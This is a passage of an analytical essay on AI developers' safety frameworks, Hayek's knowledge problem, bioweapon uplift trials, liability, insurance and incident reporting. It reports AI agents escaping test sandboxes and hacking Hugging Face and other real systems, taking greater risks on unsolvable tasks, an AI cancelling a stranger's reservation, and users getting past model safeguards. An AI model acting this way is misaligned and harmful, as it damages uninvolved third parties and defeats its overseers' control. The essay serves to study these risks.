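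Participants received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

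The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, mistakes that a beginner may not know enough to notice.

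After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They put the probability that it helped at about 85%.

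The trial was too small to give a clearer answer. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The observed rates of 5.2% against 6.6% therefore do not prove that the models were no help.

Even a much larger trial might not have settled whether Claude Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's threshold. The policy set the threshold at "significantly" assisting people with basic training, without defining how much help is significant. A 1.4-fold gain might matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying to make a weapon, while a 2.6-fold gain might matter little if almost everyone still failed.

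The conditions also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. METR warns that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that other people may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A short trial may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

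More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People apparently used videos to learn skills that are hard to explain in writing, which complicates the usual view of tacit knowledge.

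### Written tests give a different answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert results, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of them.

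The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. But a developer that had seen only the first kind of evidence would have judged the risk very differently from one that had seen only the second. Hayek's warning about trusting whatever is easiest to measure applies here, although the more realistic study is also less precise.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is evidence against any forecast that safeguards in general would hold. We can infer little about ASL-3 from it, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4.

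### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came in. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. People with a strong general forecasting record came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

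There were only 17 virologists, so their poor results may be partly due to chance. If they aren't, they suggest a limit to local knowledge. Someone who has done a procedure for years knows it well but may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, and so may misjudge what a beginner could manage. A developer faces the same difficulty when it asks experts to estimate how much a model would help an amateur.

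Scores on standard tests, by contrast, have been rising faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, as Parry and colleagues note. A company can therefore correctly predict a rising score and still overestimate what people will do with the model.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their definition included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their answer. They said they would raise the figure to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. But they expected the AI group's success rate to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

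Nobody can check whether 0.3% or 0.2% was the better estimate. It was more useful that the forecasters said in advance how a particular result would change their minds. METR similarly recommends that developers think beforehand about which trial results should trigger a safeguard.

### Later models and better-trained users

Developers soon replaced the models used in the trial. By METR's count, four new leading models came out while it was still running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took the full attention of a team of four for over a year, while its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of some leading written tests.

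For its 2026 models, Anthropic has relied on its own assessments. In June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it was uncertain. In July, it treated the more capable Claude Opus 5 as having the ability described in the first row of its table. By September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had that ability. If those judgements are right, the forecast Anthropic made after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet was roughly correct, although nobody can say exactly when a model first had the ability.

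People with more training may gain more from AI than novices do. In Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of their plans was fully workable.

Results like these matter most for the second row of Anthropic's table, which covers help with novel weapons. In June the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. In an outside review of the public evidence for that conclusion, MCNAIR points to the company's dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that its reviewers knew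 of dated from May.

This history somewhat supports acting before the evidence is complete. METR distinguishes when a company should start developing a safeguard from when the safeguard has to work reliably. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, and using them early lets a company reduce the number of harmless requests they block. Anthropic activated ASL-3 nine months before the results of the laboratory trial appeared. If it had waited for those results, it would have found no clear need for classifiers and would have had much less experience with them when it released its more capable models in 2026.

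### What a year without an attack proves

Developers introduce safeguards to prevent a biological catastrophe, so both they and their critics should expect a year without an attack. The absence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, though a critic might say it does.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, the chance of an attack in a given year is 2% without safeguards and 0.2% with them. If it isn't, there will be no attack. After a year with safeguards and no attack, the observer should lower her estimate that the model is dangerous to about 49.95%. Even if the company had used no safeguards, the estimate should fall only to about 49.5%.

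By the same calculation, Anthropic can't count the year as a success. Researchers learn more by testing the ability and the safeguard separately. Hong and colleagues tested the ability alone, using models without classifiers, and Anthropic tests the safeguard with its bug bounty. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the bounty and other searches had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified remedies for them.

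### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework did well at anticipating which hacking abilities would arrive. The company rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026 and Astra "Critical" about seven months later. It had described both levels before any of its models reached either, although OpenAI itself decided when each model had done so.

Forecasts about hacking should be easier to check than forecasts about biological weapons. In a realistic hacking test, a model attacks a working computer system and either gets in or doesn't. This comes much closer to measuring the harm itself than a test of biological knowledge does, because a person would still have to do laboratory work to make a biological weapon.

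The July attack on Hugging Face showed that the ability OpenAI had identified could cause real harm, and that the company had been wrong to rely on sandboxes to control it.

Anthropic's position on cyberattacks is less consistent. It dropped cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, perhaps because it thought them unlikely to be catastrophic, as Williams and Freund suggest. In September, it released its newest model in two forms. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". Nothing has yet refuted the view that cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic's restrictions on both fields in its products suggest that it is less confident about the difference between them than its policy implies.

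### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to check, partly because a model can meet it in two ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the threshold as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

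For the second route, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. It compares progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models under those conditions. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, so extra progress that came mainly from more chips or staff would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

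In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had not met the threshold by either route and was "not close to" replacing its researchers. METR's reviewers thought it plausible that that month's models had already met it. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought in February that there was a reasonable probability of reaching this level of ability within two years. That forecast looks good, but Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold in April and July, so the one it says it has met isn't quite the one its leaders had in mind.

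A bigger problem with treating the November finding as confirmation is that the policy says "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold by making a forecast. It told investors that it predicted progress would double, and if progress doesn't double, the finding will have been a false alarm. Anthropic has a good reason to accept that risk, because if it waited to observe the faster rate over several generations of models, it would learn that research had accelerated only after the models it was worried about already existed.

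An early warning also has milder consequences for Anthropic than it used to. Under the old policy, a finding like this implied very strong safeguards or a pause. Under the current one, the most definite new duty is to get an outside review of a Risk Report that covers such a model, if the public version leaves out important information. The company must also delay such a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its rivals, it must wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If there is strong evidence that all the rivals with such models can already argue this, it must wait until it matches their protection. Karnofsky expected honest risk reporting to become easier once the consequences were less severe. The November finding fits that expectation, though a single case is weak evidence.

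### What Anthropic can't specify in advance

Anthropic's forecasts about details have done worst. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, an ASL-3 model, in May 2025 without publicly defining ASL-4. The company said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for this model, but outsiders could hardly check this without knowing what ASL-4 was. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred to the October 2024 revision. In March 2025, before that release, Anthropic had also dropped a closely related promise about tests.

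Another early forecast was too cautious. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards, but it kept the ability as a reason to run more tests.

In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic admitted that it could give little detail in advance about future safeguards or future tests. It had found lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". It still uses the term ASL for protections already in place, but for future models it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the kinds of attacker the argument should cover.

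A Hayekian critic could point out that Anthropic has some of the best information in the world about its own models and still couldn't specify the next level of protection two years ahead. The critic could argue that if the company that wrote the first framework can't do this, outsiders should give little weight to detailed thresholds from anyone. A defender could reply that Anthropic made a mistake, discovered it by trying, and replaced a prediction of particulars with something closer to a pattern prediction, as Hayek would have advised. Both arguments are reconstructions from Hayek's premises.

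The critic is right about the original promises, since Anthropic dropped them for roughly the reason Hayek would have given. But the admission is about future models. The company can still describe the classifiers and security controls for its existing models in detail, because it has run them.

The defender's reply also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check an argument as easily as a named test. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". Anthropic could reduce the problem by saying, before each new trial, which results would lead it to strengthen or relax its safeguards.

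| Forecast | Outcome so far | Confidence in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would soon approach or cross the first biological weapons threshold (Anthropic, 2025) | Unclear for Claude Opus 4; Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had the ability | Moderate, because Anthropic assessed its own models |
| The need for ASL-3 could not be ruled out for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | No compelling evidence of high risk by February 2026 | High that the company was uncertain; low on whether the model needed the safeguards |
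| With mid-2025 models, 27% of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks, against 12% without AI (median in Parry and colleagues) | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it (Hong and colleagues) | High that the forecast was too optimistic about novices; low on whether AI gave a smaller benefit |
| Models might reach two levels of dangerous hacking ability (OpenAI, 2025) | OpenAI reported the lower level in February 2026 and the higher in September | Fairly high |
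| Sandboxes would contain models during tests (OpenAI) | Agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | High that the safeguard failed |
| A reasonable probability of reaching the automated research threshold within two years (Anthropic's leaders, February 2026) | Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met a revised threshold | Low, because the finding relies on expected progress |
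| Anthropic could define each new safety level before it was needed (2023) | Anthropic dropped the promise and later said it couldn't give such detail | High that the forecast failed |

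## Can separate companies learn about rare harms that fall on others?

Separate companies can learn quickly from accidents that happen fairly often and are easy to trace, but experience can teach them very little about a catastrophe that might happen once in several decades. Most of the damage from such a catastrophe would fall on people who had never dealt with the company responsible. Liability, insurance and incident reports could supply some of the missing information, but in 2026 they were still poor substitutes for the losses that lead companies to correct their mistakes in an ordinary market.

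A restaurant that serves bad food loses customers, and the owner has to improve the cooking or close. Hayek's case for letting people plan separately depends on losses like this reaching the person who made the mistake in time to correct it. A developer whose model helped somebody make a biological weapon might have had no earlier losses to warn it, and might pay for only a small part of the damage.

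### What Hayek conceded

Hayek knew that markets don't correct every mistake. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that competition and private property are useful only if an owner benefits from everything useful his property does and suffers for all the damage it causes. Sometimes no law can ensure this. A factory owner, for example, can't confine his smoke and noise to his own land or to neighbours who have agreed to accept them for a payment. Hayek's other examples were deforestation and some methods of farming. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. In these cases, Hayek wrote, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism".

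Hayek also accepted that a government might ban certain poisons or require special precautions in their use. Such rules make production more expensive, but he thought they could be well worth it. For him, the only question was whether their advantages outweighed the social costs, provided they affected all producers equally and weren't used as a hidden way of controlling prices. He added that the need to regulate where competition can't work doesn't justify suppressing it elsewhere.

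A follower of Hayek therefore can't reject an AI safety rule just because it interferes with a market. But Hayek's concession doesn't solve the knowledge problem, since whoever designs the substitute for market prices still has to find out how much harm the smoke does. A company's own framework is also a poor fit for the substitute he described, because it binds only the company that wrote it.

AI systems already cause small harms to third parties. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* mentions a system that cancelled a stranger's reservation to help its user jump a waiting list. The user, who was the developer's customer, got what he wanted, so he had no reason to complain.

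### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that twelve developers each go a year without causing a catastrophe, which gives twelve company-years of evidence. Suppose also that each has the same yearly risk, p, and that the risks are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself twelve times. At 95% confidence, a statistician rules out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value she can't rule out is the solution to

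(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

At a yearly risk of 22% per company, twelve companies would cause between two and three catastrophes in an average year. The calculation doesn't imply that the real risk is anywhere near that high. There may be excellent reasons to think the risk is tiny, but the clean record doesn't show that it is.

The statistician needs about 300 company-years without a catastrophe to get the upper limit below 1%, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is just under 0.05. Twelve developers would take 25 years to accumulate that many, and their models and safeguards would have to stay the same throughout. But developers replace their models within months, and years in which models were too weak to hurt many people provide little evidence about stronger ones.

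The companies aren't independent either. Their frameworks are so alike that several may share a flaw nobody has noticed, and in the worst case, twelve similar companies provide little more evidence than one.

When catastrophes are rare, it is very hard for competition to reveal the best framework. Suppose one company's rules keep its yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and a rival's keep it at 0.5%. The chance that neither causes one in ten years is about 86%. Customers and regulators would probably see no catastrophe from either company, and couldn't tell that one had been twice as dangerous as the other.

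### Who pays for a delay

Even a company that knew the risk exactly might not act on it. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $100 million in lost sales but remove a 1-in-200 chance of $100 billion in damage, which amounts to $500 million of expected harm. Society as a whole, including the company, would be an expected $400 million better off if the company waited.

But suppose the company would bear only 10% of the harm, through compensation, lost customers and damage to its own property. The delay then saves it $50 million and costs it $100 million, so it loses $50 million by waiting. It breaks even when its share of the harm, s, satisfies

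s × $500 million = $100 million

so s has to be 20%. Below that share, an honest and well-informed company that cares only about profit will release the model.

For the largest disasters, a company may be unable to pay even 20% of the damage. One with $50 billion of assets that did $1 trillion of damage could pay at most 5%, even if a court ordered more. The financial incentive to prevent a disaster is therefore weakest for the largest ones. Many people who work for developers want to prevent a catastrophe for its own sake. That motive may well matter more than the financial incentive, but it is a different mechanism from the one that makes a restaurant improve its food.

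### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 by pointing to another difficulty, which it calls a collective action problem. It argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, so people may be no safer if one company pauses while the others carry on with weak safeguards. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, much of which requires working with the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

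If four-fifths of the $500 million in harm in the example would happen anyway through rivals' models, the delay averts only $100 million, which just covers its cost. A delay that would be well worth it if every developer joined in may be nearly pointless for one company on its own, even if that company cares about strangers as much as about its shareholders.

Karnofsky thinks AI developers are not currently in a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in game theory where two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each is tempted to go ahead. If they were, one company's pause might help to persuade the others. But he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. The company that paused would look deluded, because it couldn't yet show that the danger was real. He also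 says that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, so a company may have more influence on regulation if it stays in front.

He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be the best way to raise the alarm, but he isn't confident he could describe them precisely enough to make a promise.

His point about rivals is plausible, but his point about the race leader is weaker, because a company could use it to justify staying ahead at almost any level of risk. Anthropic's argument is also awkward because every developer can make it about all the others. If they all do, nobody waits, and each can truthfully say that its own delay would have achieved little.

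Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of this reasoning. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals would anyway, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must also approve the report. These rules make the argument harder to use casually but don't prohibit it.

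The strength of the collective-action argument also depends on the harm. A would-be poisoner whom one developer turns away can try another developer's model, so one company's caution may achieve little. But if a company's own agents attack somebody's computers during a test, the company can stop the attack by ending the test, and no rival will carry it out instead. The argument is therefore a poor excuse for careless testing, which caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

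### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models when their agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither Hugging Face nor the others whose systems, accounts or data the agents reached had agreed to take part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into someone's account with another service. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, adds that the agents reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers.

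Hugging Face itself discovered the attack and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that staff had found no tampering with the site's public models and had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose AI was behind it. They had to rebuild the affected machines, hire outside investigators and work around the clock, and they advised all users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and admitted the company's part on 21 July.

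Hugging Face also suffered from other developers' caution. To work out what had happened, its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. The blocked vaccine researcher had the same problem, but Hugging Face was already the victim of an AI developer's mistake when it was refused help. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards and was sharing its experience with the companies concerned.

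OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. As in Gogoll's invented examples, much of the knowledge the company needed was scattered among its own people, who didn't put it together. It is easy to judge this too harshly afterwards, because a large company gets many false alarms.

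OpenAI learned things from the attack that it had not learned in years without one. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed among themselves during the attack. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly had kept going and taken greater risks. OpenAI also found that it already had useful protection but hadn't applied it to its own tests. Later runs showed that giving the model the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

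OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned run. It moved staff to security and safety work and began to reward models for reporting that a task was broken or for stopping safely. It also set clearer rules about who may halt a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company says these measures came at a significant cost and delayed its research.

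Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April, and Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

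Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework. The pauses that summer don't quite refute him, because they were short and OpenAI was responding to an accident, though it also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. But they suggest that a company will accept an expensive delay once the harm is obvious and everyone knows who caused it.

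OpenAI may also have borne an unusually large share of this harm. Its agents broke into its own systems too and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. It lost research time, and state prosecutors began asking for its documents. If its share was above the 20% in the example, it had a financial reason to change. A developer whose model helped a stranger make a weapon would have no damage to its own servers and might not know that its model was involved.

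### Liability

A law that made developers pay for all the damage they cause would raise their share of the harm to 100% until they ran out of money. It would also use local knowledge, because injured people know what they have lost and have a reason to prove it. No central authority would have to predict every possible accident. A Hayekian should find this the most attractive substitute, and Dickinson would rely mainly on it.

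Courts can also give voluntary promises some legal force, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability*. To decide whether somebody was negligent, American judges look at what was reasonable as well as what was usual. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver. This was common, but the court found against the tug's owner because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A court might similarly ask why an AI developer had left out a cheap safeguard that its rivals used, or that the developer itself had called necessary.

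That possibility has a drawback, because future opponents can quote a strict standard in a developer's framework if the developer falls short of it. *Rogue AI* tells companies to treat their records of safeguards and testing as future exhibits in court. A cautious legal department might respond by making the framework vaguer.

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack have so far produced little like a price for the harm. Hugging Face had the clearest claim, but it had taken no legal action by the end of September, and the chip maker Nvidia had bought it earlier that month. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI instead, under California's laws on hacking and unfair competition. It accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.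 LASST claimed it was harmed because it had to divert staff from other work to explain the attack to regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

LASST is seeking an order rather than damages. Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*, an Italian report on the case, says LASST wants the order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to end practices it considers unsafe. This might prevent another attack, but OpenAI and its rivals wouldn't learn from it how much an attack like this costs.

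Liability also requires someone to trace the harm. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still couldn't identify the model until OpenAI came forward. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model had helped, or whether the attacker would have managed without it. Responsibility is even harder to assign when one company develops a model, another tests it and a third uses it. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for damage intruders cause. They would hold AI companies similarly responsible for misuse.

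The nuclear industry also shows the limits of liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can count on quick payment up to the cap, but an accident can cause more damage than the cap covers. Like the company in the example, operators make decisions about this further damage, but other people will mostly bear it.

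### Insurance

An insurance premium would be the closest equivalent to Hayek's price of tin. A developer would only need to know that running a certain test without monitoring added, say, $30 million a year to its premium, not which accidents at other companies had worried its insurer. The insurer would see claims from many companies, so it could learn faster than any one of them, and it would lose money if it judged badly.

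Some insurers already examine AI models before covering them, often by simulating how frequently they make errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls this a de facto audit. The audit could be useful even if the policy covers much less than the possible loss, because the insurer is an outsider risking its own money on its judgement.

AI insurance is currently far too limited to put a price on catastrophe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, which is 0.05% of a $100 billion disaster. The head of Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks, said the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially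 the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Its insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Like everyone else, insurers are short of evidence, because they set prices from past losses and AI has a short record of them. Many have responded by refusing coverage. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A refusal gives some information, since it shows that people who are paid to judge risks don't want this one. But it gives much less than a premium would, because a blanket exclusion treats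 careful and careless developers alike.

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses that insurers won't. That might help victims, but unless the government charged riskier companies more, it would reduce the developers' share of the harm and make the delay in the example even less attractive to them. Allen worries instead that a lack of insurance will slow innovation and adoption. His paper for the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), proposes four policy changes to build a healthy AI insurance market, which he thinks would speed up the use of AI.

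### Incident reports and near misses

Companies can learn much faster from near misses than from catastrophes, because near misses are more common. Suppose that six developers each have five serious near misses a year, and that six others adopt a new rule that halves that rate. The first group would then expect 30 near misses in a year and the second 15. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, so one year of data might be enough to show that the rule worked, whereas waiting for enough catastrophes to compare could take decades.

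Developers can learn from one another about rare harms only if they share what they find. Anthropic's break-ins began in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't report them until after OpenAI had admitted its own. If Anthropic had found and published them in the spring, OpenAI's staff might have taken their own warnings in May and June more seriously. After OpenAI's admission, others followed within weeks, without a central authority ordering them to. Hayek would recognise this as a kind of decentralised learning, though it began only after another company had been harmed.

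Voluntary reports also let the company control what outsiders learn. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to investigate the attack, and they produced a 91-page report. But OpenAI limited their task to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the missed warnings in May and June. To its credit, OpenAI described those warnings itself. In November, California's prosecutors sued the company. According to SGGP, they say it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had made only 27 of them public. No court has tested that claim yet, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial.

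Incident counts can mislead even when everyone is honest. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that hardly looks, so it will seem more dangerous. If customers or courts punish it for the higher number, it has a reason to monitor less. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that officials had got used to overlooking uncomfortable knowledge while still following formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues recommend outside checks as well as thorough records. Aviation rules require both for software, and they argue that this has helped the industry innovate by making liability more predictable.

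Developers learn most from near misses that have the same causes as the disaster people fear. Agents that break into a company's servers during a test may well reveal weaknesses that could later lead to something much worse. Developers have less to study when the risk is biological weapons. A person who follows a model's advice at home, fails and gives up is a near miss, but he won't report it, and the developer will see only another conversation about biology.

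## When do separate company frameworks become one plan?

Separate company frameworks become one plan when a developer can no longer depart from the common rules on its own judgement. By that test, the frameworks of 2026 are still separate plans, though very similar ones. Developers could lose this freedom if they agreed to act together, if a law fixed what their frameworks contain, or if a government punished a company for keeping its own rules.

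In 1945 Hayek called planning by organised industries, or monopoly, a "halfway house" between separate plans and a single one. He remarked that many people talk about it but few like it when they see it. He didn't say why. Judging from the rest of his essay, a likely reason is that an organised industry has the faults of both systems. It makes one decision for everybody and ignores members who know better, as a central board does. It also pursues its own interests like any seller, but without competitors to restrain it.

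A dozen developers with similar frameworks don't fit that description yet. Someone with authority has to do the delegating, and no government has given these companies the power to bind one another or keep newcomers out.

### How alike the frameworks are

METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found many of the same elements, including capability thresholds, rules about when to test, protection for model weights, safeguards for released models, and conditions for halting work. Some companies leave some of these out. The companies disagree more about which dangers to cover, as OpenAI and Anthropic do over cyberattacks.

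Developers' safety frameworks may be similar because developers imitate one another or because they have agreed on common terms. An outsider can tell which only when a developer tries to change its framework and rivals either penalise it or don't. Developers have changed their frameworks often, sometimes in opposite directions, and no rival has penalised them for it, which points to imitation.

Imitation can still be costly if everyone copies the same mistake. Suppose that five developers' models all have the same dangerous ability, and that any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five companies use the same test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the danger. If they use five independent tests, the chance that all of them miss it is

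0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. But it takes only one company to release a dangerous model, and the chance that at least one of the five tests misses the danger is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. So if the companies keep their results to themselves, variety makes it more likely that somebody releases the dangerous model. If they share their results and act on them, one company's discovery can protect everyone. Real tests have overlapping weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller, but separate tests with shared results are much better than either a single common test or separate tests that companies keep secret.

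### Sharing results and agreeing to pause

Hayek's essay allows for developers to exchange test results. He wrote that society can use scattered knowledge either by bringing it to a central authority or by giving separate planners the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. Exchanging test results is an example of the second, since each developer still decides what to do.

The main channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum funds independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though few details are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public, so neither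 could warn the other before a release.

A joint slowdown differs from separate frameworks because the companies would make one decision together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of AI progress. He also called for outside evaluators embedded in each company and for global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Coordination is attractive because a company that slows down alone may achieve little. But people call it a cartel when the leading sellers in an ordinary industry agree on how fast to release new products.

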